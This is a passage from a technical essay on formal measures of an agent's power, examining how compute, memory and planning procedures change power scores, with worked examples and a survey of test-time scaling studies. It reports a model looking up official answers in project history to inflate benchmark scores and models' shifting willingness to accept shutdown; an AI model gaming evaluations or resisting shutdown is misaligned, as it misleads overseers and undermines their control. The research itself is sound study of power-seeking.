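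The result depends on which procedure the modeller chooses. At the same fork, "left" is power-seeking for one procedure and "right" for another, so people who disagree about how an agent thinks will disagree about which actions bring it power. This dependence is appropriate for a question about one known agent, since the agent's way of thinking is part of what it can do. It is more of a problem for a claim about agents in general, which would have to hold across many procedures.

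Comparing measures can show how much an agent's power depends on its software and how much on its hardware. The wasteful robot scores 1/2 with its own procedure, the best program on its machine scores 2/3, and a perfect planner scores 10/11. Better software could therefore add about 0.17 to the robot's power, and better hardware could then add up to about 0.24 more.

Daniel Filan, who was also in the audience for Turner's talk, raised a different objection. Both the shared-program and own-procedure measures require an agent that accepts a goal as input, and many agents don't. A learning algorithm such as Q-learning turns a reward signal into a policy, but an Atari player trained this way just plays Atari. It may have a goal somewhere in its neural network, but there is no obvious place to insert another one. Turner replied that people may not literally divide into a goal and a goal-independent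 algorithm either, but that the division is still a useful abstraction. Anyone calculating either measure for a real system would have to worry about whether the system divides this way.

For the Atari player, one could instead measure the training process, which does accept different goals. The result would show what someone can achieve by running the training, so it would describe the trainer's power more than the player's. An agent that follows written instructions is easier to measure, because one can change the instruction and keep everything else the same. For a system that accepts goals neither through training nor through instructions, the own-procedure measure has no clear value.

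### Making the budget part of the state

Turner and colleagues conclude that "bounded agents gain power by improving pol", their planning procedure, and by moving to places where their current procedure does well. Only the second is an action in their model. The procedure is a fixed function outside the environment, so nothing the agent does can improve it. The definition can be used to compare two agents with different processors, but it does not connect buying a processor to better planning.

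To connect them, we can make the budget part of the state. The agent is then at a pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* describes its surroundings and *b* is its present budget. At every step it plans again with whatever budget it has, using a procedure pol<sub>b</sub>, and its action may change both *s* and *b*. The value of the pair for a goal *R* is what the agent really goes on to earn:

$$W_R(s,b)=R(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[W_R(s',b')\big],\qquad P(s,b)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[W_R(s,b)-R(s)\big]$$

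The expectation in the first formula is over the next pair (*s*′, *b*′), given the action that pol<sub>b</sub> selects.

Adding a processor to the environment did not help POWER measure the value of compute, because its formula still used the best of all policies. The measure here instead uses the actions the agent would actually choose with budget *b*. The reward depends only on *s*, so the agent gets no reward merely for having the new computer. If a lamp replaces the computer, *b* does not increase and the extra power disappears.

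Suppose the ten-door hall contains a vending machine that sells processors. If the robot ignores the machine, it can examine two rooms and has a power of 2/3. If it spends a step buying a processor that is five times as fast, it reaches a state with the same doors but a power of 10/11. Buying the processor is therefore more power-seeking than standing still.

The robot has to use its old processor to decide whether to buy the new one. If its procedure never considers vending machines, its power stays at 2/3, even with the machine in front of it. The power of a state therefore depends partly on whether the agent can find the upgrade with its current compute budget.

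The same approach helps with Rob Miles's puzzle about the prisoner who works out an escape plan. If the state also includes the agent's memory, finishing the plan moves the prisoner to a new state. The prisoner's procedure can now reach outcomes it couldn't reach before, so power goes up.

The modeller has to be careful about which conclusions count as part of the state. An escape plan is useful for most goals, but a note that "room seven is best" is true only for the robot's current goal. The formula averages over other goals, for which the note would be wrong, so the modeller should either leave such notes out or let the agent recalculate them for each goal.

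In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) had already put an agent's computer inside its environment, though for a different purpose. They wanted to define intelligence for agents that the world can alter or destroy. They began with bounded optimality and let the agent's program rewrite itself, so that at each step it produced an action and its own successor within fixed limits on time and memory. They then let the environment store the program and change it. In the last version, the environment also runs the program, so it determines how much computation the agent gets, and a separate time limit is unnecessary. The agent's actions can also improve the device it runs on.

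With ℓ<sub>t</sub> for the agent's program at step *t*, the final definition gives a history of programs this value:

$$V(\ell_{<t})=\sum_{\ell_t}\rho(\ell_t\mid \ell_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\ell_{1:t})+V(\ell_{1:t})\big]$$

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces ℓ<sub>t</sub> after the earlier programs, *u* is the utility of the history, and γ<sub>t</sub> is the weight on step *t*. The optimal agent is the highest-value initial program below a certain length. This limit applies only at the start, and the program can then grow as far as its environment allows.

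This goes further than adding a number *b* to the state, because the whole agent is part of the environment. But it defines the best agent for one fixed utility function, so it can measure power only if a range of goals is added. Choosing a new initial program for each goal would repeat the mistake of the tailored-program measure. The same initial program would have to serve every goal and learn which goal it had after it started running.

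Full embedding also makes it harder to say whose power the measure describes. Orseau and Ring give the example of an agent made of cells in a grid, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent scores a point for each step that a pattern called its "heart" survives. As it interacts with the surrounding cells, the boundary between them may blur or disappear. Sunehag faces a milder version of this problem with software libraries, which a modeller can treat as part of a system or as an outside resource. The choice affects the result, so it has to stay the same throughout a comparison.

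An agent that reasons about its own future versions faces additional difficulties. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their later selves as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, some naive approaches let the agent put off an important task forever. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by comparing programs from the outside and selecting the best one, whether or not it reasons about itself. The pair (*s*, *b*) allows the same approach, because the modeller calculates the agent's power and the agent doesn't have to.

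### Measuring the power of real people

Work on human power has gone furthest in replacing the perfect planner with a description of how someone behaves. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a measure for AI systems whose purpose is to increase the power of the people around them. A goal here is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. The system estimates the probability *V*(*s*, *g*) that the person would achieve each goal *g* from state *s*, and combines the results:

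$$W(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The parameter ζ is greater than 1, usually 2, so the measure gives more weight to reliable success. When ζ is 2, a person who can achieve either of two goals for certain has one bit of power, while someone with an even chance of achieving any of four goals has none, because 4 × (1/2)² is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

Heitzig and Potham assume that people act partly from habit and partly by weighing their options imperfectly. A number β sets how reliably a person picks the better option. At 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. People also plan according to their own beliefs, which may be wrong. The model therefore uses one estimate to predict what a person will do and another to calculate how often that action will succeed.

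β may depend on the state. Heitzig and Potham point out that this gives the AI system a reason to prefer states in which people choose more reliably. Their published measure therefore counts better thinking as a gain in power, and actions can produce that gain. They suspect, but do not show, that such a system would teach people useful skills.

A revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives the formula from a list of axioms and allows any model of how people act given a goal. It also compares the new measure with empowerment, the older information-based measure. If people are fully rational and ζ is 1, a person's measured power in a simple one-step choice is at least as high as their empowerment. This no longer holds for people with limited rationality, because their mistakes lower the new measure but not their empowerment.

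The difference shows up when an AI system decides how many options to offer someone. Suppose each of *k* buttons achieves a different goal, and the person presses the right one with probability e<sup>β</sup>/(e<sup>β</sup> + *k* − 1). A longer menu covers more goals but makes mistakes more likely. Heitzig and Potham find that measured power is highest at about

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

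With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 buttons. The person presses the right one about 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power, compared with about 0.9 bits with two buttons and about 1.5 with a hundred. A system that maximized empowerment would keep adding buttons past 19. If β rises to 4, the best menu grows to about 54 buttons, because a person who chooses more reliably can use more options.

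Nobody can insert a goal into a person, so Filan's objection applies to people too. Heitzig and Potham can partly answer it with statistics. A model based on observations of many people with different goals can learn what people tend to do when they have a given goal, without anyone having to change a particular person's goals. But such a model describes a typical person and may be badly wrong about an unusual one.

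Any error in the model becomes an error in the measured power. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lead to wishful thinking, especially about human behaviour. For example, an AI system that overestimated β would offer people more options than they could handle and record the result as a gain in their power.

The table compares the measures by changing one thing about an agent at a time and checking whether its score can change. Hardware means compute and memory, software means the planning procedure, and knowledge means stored facts about a fixed environment that the agent can see in full. The scores are for the robot that can examine two of the ten rooms.

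| Measure | Score | Hardware | Software | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for each goal (POWER) | 10/11 | No | No | No |
| Best program for each goal | 10/11 | Only to store and carry out a plan | No | No |
| One best program for all goals | 2/3 | Yes | No, it assumes the best program | No, the best program already contains any useful facts that fit |
| The agent's own procedure | 2/3 or less | Yes, if the procedure uses it | Yes | Yes |
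| The agent's own procedure, with the budget in the state | 2/3 or less, rising to as much as 10/11 with a faster processor | Yes, and the agent can act to gain it | Yes, and the agent can act to improve it if the state includes the procedure | Yes, and the agent can act to gain it if the state includes memory |
| Heitzig and Potham's human power | In bits, on a different scale | Yes, if the behaviour model reflects it | Yes, if the behaviour model reflects it | Yes, if the behaviour model reflects it |

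## Measuring the power that comes from more compute

Suppose a shopkeeper in the ten-door hall offers the robot a faster processor in exchange for the keys to rooms nine and ten. If the robot refuses, it can still enter any of the ten rooms but has time to examine only two. If it accepts, it can enter only eight rooms but has time to examine five. Each reward is still a random number between 0 and 1, and the robot still enters the best room it has examined.

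As before, the best of *k* rooms averages *k*/(*k* + 1). For POWER, *k* is the total number of rooms, while for a budget-indexed measure, *k* is the number of rooms the robot can examine.

| | Rooms | Examinations | POWER | Budget-indexed measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10 | 2 | 10/11 (0.91) | 2/3 (0.67) |
| Accept | 8 | 5 | 8/9 (0.89) | 5/6 (0.83) |

By POWER, refusing is the power-seeking action. By the budget-indexed measure, accepting is.

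Counting the goals for which the trade helps or hurts gives the same reversal as averaging over goals. The trade hurts a perfect planner for 20% of goals, because room nine or ten was the best of the ten, and it never helps. A robot that examines the rooms in order gains whenever the best of the first five is room three, four or five, which is 60% of goals, and it never loses.

The robot could give up many more than two rooms for the processor and still benefit. If it gave up seven of the ten, it would examine all three that remained and average 3/4, which is still better than 2/3. But a robot that can already examine ten rooms gains nothing from the processor and should refuse to give up any rooms for it, as a perfect planner would.

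### What another examination is worth

The power gained from extra compute also depends on how the rewards vary. With rewards between 0 and 1, a robot that has examined eight rooms already averages 0.89, so it has little left to gain. Some distributions have no upper limit. If the rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, most are small but a few are several times the average, and the best of *k* averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*. Very large rewards are more common still in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the one used in the last column of the table, where every reward is at least 1 and the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*².

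| Rooms examined | Gain, uniform rewards | Gain, exponential rewards | Gain, heavy-tailed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 1.44 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 2.05 |

With uniform rewards, each doubling of the budget adds less than the one before. With exponential rewards, the gain from each doubling approaches a constant, the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69). With heavy-tailed rewards, the gain keeps growing. The three columns use different scales, so only their shapes are comparable. Because these shapes differ, we can't say how much power a processor adds without first specifying what the agent's goals might be like.

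Examinations may also use up resources, such as electricity. Suppose there are many rooms with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each examination subtracts 0.01 from the agent's total. The ninth examination raises the expected reward by 1/90, or about 0.011, which is more than it subtracts. The tenth raises it by only 1/110, or about 0.009, so the agent does best to stop at nine, with an expected reward of 0.90 minus 0.09 for the examinations. An agent may therefore want only a limited amount of compute even when it can buy more.

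If each examination subtracted a hundredth as much from the reward, the best number of examinations would rise from 9 to 99, or from about 100 to about 10,000 with exponential rewards. These figures are for one decision, so an agent with a million decisions to make would want that many examinations for each.

A robot that decides after each room whether to examine another can do better than one that fixes the number of rooms in advance. If the best reward so far is *x*, examining another room improves it by (1 − *x*)²/2 on average. This is more than the 0.01 deducted for each room until *x* reaches about 0.86, so the robot should stop at the first room with a reward above 0.86. It will examine about seven rooms on average and end up with an average of 0.86 after deductions, compared with 0.81 for the robot that always examines nine.

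### Calculation as a kind of information

The rule for stopping at 0.86 applies the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines this as the improvement an agent can expect in its decision if it performs a computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for the computing. The agent should stop thinking and act once no computation has a positive value. The idea adapts an older theory about the value of information. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that the information here is internal, because the agent gets it by thinking rather than by looking at the world.

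Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, turned the choice of what to think about into a decision process of its own. Its states are the results the agent has calculated so far. In each state the agent can run another computation at a cost *c*, or stop and take the action that now looks best. They prove that the best way of doing this has a limited appetite:

$$\mathbb{E}[N]\ \le\ \frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i U_i\big]-\max_i \mu_i\Big)$$

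Here *N* is the number of computations, *U<sub>i</sub>* is the true value of action *i*, and μ<sub>i</sub> is the agent's current estimate of it. The bracket is the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain from being told the true value of every action. With many rooms and a cost of 0.01, the bracket is 1 − 1/2 and the bound is 50 examinations, well above the seven the robot needs.

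The bound applies to the average, and a single decision can take far longer. In one example from the paper, an agent compares a safe action that works half the time with a risky one that works either a third or two thirds of the time. It can simulate the risky action any number of times. Successes and failures may keep cancelling out, so no fixed number of simulations is always enough, although the agent eventually stops with probability one.

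Hay and colleagues show that an agent that considers only one further computation at a time tends to stop too early, because it often takes several results to change its mind about what to do. Measuring compute in small steps can therefore mislead, since a slightly faster processor may give an agent no extra power even if a much faster one would give it a lot.

A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1966 suggests that free computing can never do harm. The theorem shows that free information never has negative expected value for an agent that maximizes expected utility, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway.

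Tarsney applies this reasoning to thinking. In this framework, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Learning something new can only widen the range, since the agent can still choose any of the old lotteries by ignoring what it learned. Tarsney counts cognitive self-improvement as a case of this when it lets the agent extract more information from evidence it already has. An agent can therefore gain power by doing a calculation, which is never possible under POWER.

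Tarsney also treats compute as an all-purpose resource, like money or energy. If it raised the chance of success at every goal an agent might have, an agent with almost any goals would choose to have more of it and would accept some small risk to get it. Tarsney calls this step more tenuous, because few resources help with every goal.

To treat thought as free information, an agent must be uncertain about what it will conclude. This is odd in standard probability theory, which gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an agent would learn nothing by calculating one. The agent in Tarsney's model has to treat the result of its calculation as a chance event.

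Tarsney's argument also requires the agent's current confidence in an answer to equal the average confidence it expects to have after calculating. For the keypad whose code is four digits of π, a robot might start by giving each possible code a 1 in 10,000 chance. If it calculates the code, its confidence in 4071 will become either 1 or 0, but the average over the results it might get is still 1 in 10,000.

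Finally, the agent has to respond correctly to what it concludes. Suppose a robot's memory of a door code is right 90% of the time. The robot also has a free calculator that is right only half the time, and it believes whatever the calculator shows. Using the calculator cuts its chance of opening the door from 90% to 50%. A second robot that knew how unreliable the calculator was would rely on its memory instead. Good's theorem applies only to the second robot.

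### Putting a price on changing one's mind

One way to measure power between no thought and perfect planning is to charge the agent for how far its thinking moves it from its starting habits. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive such a charge from a few axioms. An agent starts with a prior, $p_0(x)$, which is the probability that it would choose option *x* before considering what the option is worth. After thinking, it chooses with probability $p(x)$. The value of its situation is:

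$$V_\beta=\max_p\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[U]-\frac{D(p\,\|\,p_0)}{\beta}\Big\}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\beta U}\big]$$

The first term is the expected utility of the final choice. In the second, $D(p\,\|\,p_0)$ is the average of $\log(p(x)/p_0(x))$ over that choice. It measures how far the final choice is from the prior in units of information, and each unit subtracts 1/β from the expected utility. Averaging $V_\beta$ over many goals gives a measure of power for each budget β.

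As β approaches 0, the penalty for using information becomes so large that the agent follows its prior. The penalty disappears as β grows without limit, so the agent always takes the best option and the average over goals becomes that of a perfect planner.

For example, suppose one of the ten rooms is worth 1, the rest are worth nothing, and the prior gives all ten equal probability. Without thinking, the robot picks the right room a tenth of the time, for a value of 0.1. At β = 3 it picks the right room 69% of the time, and subtracting 0.33 for the information it uses leaves a value of 0.36. A perfect planner gets 1. These values are the same whichever room is worth 1, so they are also the averages over all ten versions of the goal.

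Ortega and Braun show that an agent that draws options at random and keeps the best one behaves approximately as the formula predicts, with β standing for the number of draws. In one of their examples, the agent draws from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 10, in which high numbers are rare. If each draw reduces the payoff by 0.02, the best sample size is 35, because further draws would reduce the payoff by more than they are expected to add.

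The measure is easy to calculate, but it leaves out the computation needed to find the answer. Someone who starts with no idea of a four-digit code needs about 13.3 bits of information to enter the right one. That figure is the same whether the code is the first four digits of π, which many people know by heart, or four digits a trillion places further on. A researcher could assign very different values of β to two agents with very different computers, but the formula doesn't show how to calculate β from processor speed. Ortega and Braun leave the link to the running time and memory needs of algorithms for later work.

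### Estimating the curve for a real system

Researchers can measure directly how a real system's performance changes with compute. They choose many goals, run the system on each one at several compute budgets, and average the results at each budget. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calls the resulting line a test-time scaling curve, because "test time" is the machine-learning term for the period when a trained system is in use. The paper says researchers should state their unit of compute. For language models, this is often the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word.

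Most existing curves of performance against compute come from benchmarks in which every task has its own files and tools. They therefore average over surroundings as well as goals, as Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality does. None of the studies below changed only the goal while keeping the surroundings fixed, so they show how compute affects performance and only indirectly how it affects power.

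Researchers have already applied this idea to board games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks varied in size and training length, and the boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones then had the networks play each other and gave each one an Elo rating, a score used to predict who will win. A 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning.

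Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the games. Jones noticed that a toy model gives the same figure. In it, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with *k* draws beats a rival with *m* draws with probability *k*/(*k* + *m*), so a player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time.

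If the toy model is right, an agent in such a contest gains exactly as much by halving its rival's compute as by doubling its own, and neither side gains if both double. The power an agent gets from compute here depends on how much others have, whereas the robot alone in its hall benefits from a faster processor no matter what anyone else owns. Jones thought the model's match with Hex might be a coincidence and wanted to see the model tested in other games.

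Jones also varied how many future positions the networks searched during play. With ten times as much training, a network could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. The difference between training and search matters for a budget-indexed measure because training changes the agent's planning procedure, while search at run time uses up the budget. The gains ended at perfect play, and reaching it took about seven times as much compute for each extra row on the board.

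A study of coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, uses the same arithmetic of random draws as its yardstick. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent makes independent attempts at a task and keeps the best one, its Elo rating rises by exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores, because Elo depends only on which attempt is better, not by how much. The ratings therefore can't show whether the extra compute produced a slightly better solution or a vastly better one.

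Four agents worked on fourteen open-ended tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, with five sessions per task and up to 100 million tokens per session. All four kept improving to the end. At small budgets, several improved by more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, so they were benefiting from their earlier work in a way that a fresh start would not have allowed. At the largest budgets, all four improved more slowly than that, and starting again would have been a better use of the tokens.

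How an agent divides its compute can matter as much as how much it has. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of spending 100 million tokens on a shape-packing puzzle. Three separate sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. Under an own-procedure measure, these would count as different amounts of power from the same budget. Leading human contestants in long programming competitions gained more from each doubling of time than from the one before, the opposite of the agents' trend. But the study selected those contestants by final rank, which favours anyone who improved late.

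On some tasks, extra compute helps much more. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents neural networks that another AI system had deliberately damaged and measured how much of the lost performance they restored. On nine of these problems, Google's Gemini 4 Neon restored 11% with five minutes, 25% with 25 minutes and 83% with two hours. The extra time also let the agent run more tests on the network, so part of this gain comes from observing rather than thinking.

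More compute helps an agent only if a lack of compute is limiting it. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes with its reasoning switched off, 85 with a little reasoning and 91 with a moderate amount. On a set of visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the later GPT-5.5's score rose only from 2.4% to 10.6% when its cost per item rose almost a hundredfold, and Anthropic's Fable 5 gained nothing from 31 times the spending. The paper concludes that the models failed to extract the right details from the image, and more reasoning about the wrong details doesn't fix that.

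A curve can also rise with compute for reasons other than better reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on repairing software at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons. The project history in the models' working folders contained the official repair. GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. At extra-high effort it solved 77% of the tasks, but only 59% after the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access. Part of the apparent gain from more reasoning therefore came from looking up the answer, much as free hints inflate the tailored-program measure.

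### When more reasoning lowers performance

All the formulas for the ten-door hall assume that the robot calculates each reward correctly. Suppose instead that each examination has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an enormous number. The robot enters the room with the highest number, so a single bad reading makes its choice effectively random. With two examinations, its average reward is 0.65. In a hall with plenty of rooms, the average peaks at 0.76 with six examinations and falls to 0.66 with twenty, so upgrading this robot from six examinations to twenty reduces its power.

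Real models can show the same pattern. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to hurt performance. In one, the model reads that somebody has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probability, and must count the fruits. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it worked examples largely fixed this.

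They varied the length of reasoning either by telling the model how much to reason or by sampling five answers to the same question and comparing the short ones with the long ones. The second method produced the most dramatic result. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the fruit question came with five distractions, but it showed no such fall when the researchers set the reasoning budget. A model may write more when it is already going wrong, so long reasoning could result from the error instead of causing it. The results for Opus 4 on the fruit question are stronger evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because its accuracy fell under both methods.

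The falls are also far from universal. Gema and colleagues found no drop on standard arithmetic tests, and OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady on the fruit question. Later studies with newer models mostly report small or irregular losses. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort on 89 computer tasks, it solved five new ones and failed eight that it had solved before. They ran each task only once per setting, and a check with repeated runs showed reversals at about the rate expected by chance. In *Reveree* (2026), which tests agents on working out what compiled programs do, an Opus model's score fell from 0.517 at low effort to 0.483 and then 0.448. Those scores match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so the whole decline may be a difference of two problems. Two other systems in that test did worst at medium effort and best at the highest. Faro and colleagues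 found no consistent effect of effort.

A more direct approach is to track how a model's answer changes within a single chain of reasoning. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each step and made them answer immediately. Often a model had the right answer early, kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by up to 21%, but that rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct answer. Lucky guesses may also inflate the gain, because a model that answers after every step has many chances to be right. Caldarella and colleagues point out, however, that models lost correct answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier.

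The point at which more reasoning starts to do harm seems to depend on the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts it at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) finds that models' errors also become more inconsistent as their chains of reasoning and action grow longer. That gives some reason to use extra compute on several short attempts and compare them, since inconsistent errors are less likely to match.

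More reasoning may change the goals a model appears to have. Gema and colleagues asked models how they would feel about being switched off. As the reasoning budget grew, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence about goals, and Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preferences were real. But if a model's goal does change with its budget, budget-indexed measures are no longer valid, because they compare how well an agent pursues the same goal with more and with less compute.

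These failures limit the rule that extra compute never hurts, but the rule does hold for the shared-program measure. If a fast machine can imitate a slow one, it can run the slow machine's best program, so its own best program scores at least as well. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that, across eight open models and four sets of reasoning problems, performance rose steadily with the budget as long as the researchers picked the best strategy for each budget.

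The own-procedure measure has no such guarantee, because the agent may be unable to leave compute unused. The robot with the faulty readings would lose nothing from a faster processor if it stopped after six rooms, but it would have to know to stop there. A reliable way to check answers can replace that knowledge. Sun and colleagues started each model at its lowest effort setting and raised the setting only when a test showed the answer was wrong. For every model and benchmark they tried, this did at least as well as always using the highest setting.

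## Measuring the power that comes from more memory

A robot that can see everything relevant gains nothing by remembering it, so a test for memory must include a cue that the robot sees once and has to use later. Suppose a light at the start of a corridor is red or green with equal probability. The corridor looks the same throughout and ends in two doors, where the robot can't see the light. After a red light, the left door leads to a closet and the right door to a workshop. After a green light, the rooms are swapped. The robot stays in whichever room it enters, and each room has a random reward between 0 and 1.

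A robot without memory can always go left, always go right or toss a coin. Whatever it does, it ends up in each room half the time, so it averages 1/2. With one bit of memory it can store the colour and enter the better room every time, which averages 2/3. If the light stays visible from the doors, memory adds nothing, because both robots average 2/3.

A robot needs more memory to tell more cues apart. Suppose there are eight doors in a row with a room behind each, and a sign at the start shows how many places the rooms have shifted along the row, from 0 to 7. Rooms that move past one end reappear at the other. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching one particular room and 0 for the others, and each number on the sign puts that room behind a different door. A robot with *K* memory states can sort the numbers into at most *K* groups and must pick one door for each group. That door is right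 for only one number in the group, so with *N* equally likely numbers the robot succeeds with probability *K*/*N*.

With no memory, the robot finds the room an eighth of the time. With one bit it finds the room a quarter of the time, with two bits half the time, and with three bits every time. Each of these bits adds more than the one before, but a fourth would add nothing.

The returns rise because the goal makes the second-best room worthless. If all eight rooms have random rewards between 0 and 1, a robot with two bits can pair up the numbers so that the same door leads to its favourite room for one number in each pair and its second favourite for the other. Its average reward is then 5/6, up from 1/2 without memory, and a third bit raises this only to 8/9. The value of an extra bit, like that of an extra unit of compute, therefore depends on the goals.

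### Putting a limit on memory

The usual model for problems like the corridor is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent's observations may not reveal the full state. Policies in this model normally depend on the whole history of observations and actions. As with the lamp at the entrance, a measure that maximizes over such policies gives every robot perfect recall, so all of them score 2/3.

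The programs that Russell and Subramanian consider receive only the latest observation, so a memory budget can simply limit their internal state.

A finite-state controller is a simple program of this kind. It has *K* internal states, and at each step it uses its present internal state and the latest observation to choose an action and its next internal state. With *K* = 1 it has no memory, and each doubling of *K* adds a bit. If Σ<sub>K</sub> is the set of controllers with at most *K* states, a memory-indexed version of POWER is:

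$$P_K(s)=\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_{\sigma\in\Sigma_K}G^{\sigma}_R(s)\Big]$$

This formula picks the best controller separately for each goal. Picking programs that way made the tailored-program measure useless for the ten-door hall, because the program could contain the number of the best room. The controller can't contain the light's colour, because the colour is random and the robot sees it only after the modeller has chosen the controller. In this respect memory is easier to measure than compute. But the formula still leaves out memory that helps with planning, such as a store of analysed chess positions, because it supplies the best controller for each goal without any search.

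Limiting memory also makes the calculation more tractable. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) reviews results on partially observable problems. With unlimited memory, no algorithm can always find the strategy with the best chance of reaching a target. If memory has a fixed limit and strategies can't randomize, an algorithm can decide whether some strategy reaches the target with at least a given probability, but this is NP-complete and still hard for large problems.

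The kind of memory matters as well as the amount. A robot that keeps only its last 100 observations has lost the colour by the end of a 200-step corridor, so it averages 1/2, even though it stores far more than the one bit it needs.

Memory is also easy to confuse with information. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as the ratio between a player's payoff with perfect recall and the same player's payoff when forgetful. A player with perfect recall remembers everything it once knew and did, but gains no other information. In one of the paper's games, the highest expected payoff is 2/3 for a forgetful player, 3/2 for a player with perfect recall, and 2 for a player who sees everything. Only the rise from 2/3 to 3/2 is due to memory. The rest comes from seeing the result of a chance event that the player never observed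 in the original game.

In the corridor with eight doors and one wanted room, perfect recall multiplies the robot's success by eight, and adding doors would raise that figure without limit. Berker and colleagues prove that the value of recall is NP-hard to compute or even approximate, including in one-player games. Choosing which few extra memories to give a player is also NP-hard, even for someone who can look up the optimal strategy for any version of the game.

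### Notes instead of memory

A robot with chalk could mark the corridor wall beside the doors, if it could reach the wall before losing sight of the light. More simply, it could carry a slate. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling tested this idea in *Learning Policies with External Memory*. They gave learning agents a few external bits that they could set, clear and see along with their other observations. With enough of these bits, the best memoryless policy does as well as any policy with internal memory.

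One of their tasks resembles the corridor. A cart drives back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point, and it can't sense whether it is carrying anything. Each place along the way looks the same whichever direction the cart is travelling. One bit of memory is enough to solve the problem. The cart sets the bit when it unloads, clears it when it loads, and reads it to choose which way to drive.

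If changing a bit of memory is a separate action, the agent loses at least one step whenever it makes a note. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot in the two-door corridor earns nothing until it enters a room. One step of writing reduces its score from 0.67 to 0.60, and two steps reduce it to 0.54. With three steps it would score 0.49, so it would do better to skip the note and guess. The agent could instead write while it acts, but then every action would have 2<sup>L</sup> versions for *L* bits, which gives a learning agent far more actions to try.

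External memory can work better in practice than internal memory. *The act of remembering* (2020) found that agents with external memories performed better and trained faster than agents with LSTM networks, a standard kind of neural network with internal memory. Since both used the same learning algorithm, the result may reflect how easily agents learn to use each kind of memory more than how much each can hold.

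An agent may not even need to write on purpose to store information in its environment. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some different observation came earlier. Their example is a folded page corner, which shows where a reader stopped. They prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be removed without losing any information about what comes next.

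Martin and colleagues also trained agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. This is weak evidence about memory, because a shortest path also shows the way to the goal, and the weights store what the agent has learned about which actions earn reward rather than a record of its recent past. A path that forms as the agent moves is closer to a record of where it has been, and they report that this kind of path also reduced the capacity agents needed.

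A measure of power counts a slate as part of the surroundings *s* and internal memory as part of the budget *b*. Both can give the same score in the corridor, but somebody can take the slate away or wipe it.

### What an agent can guarantee

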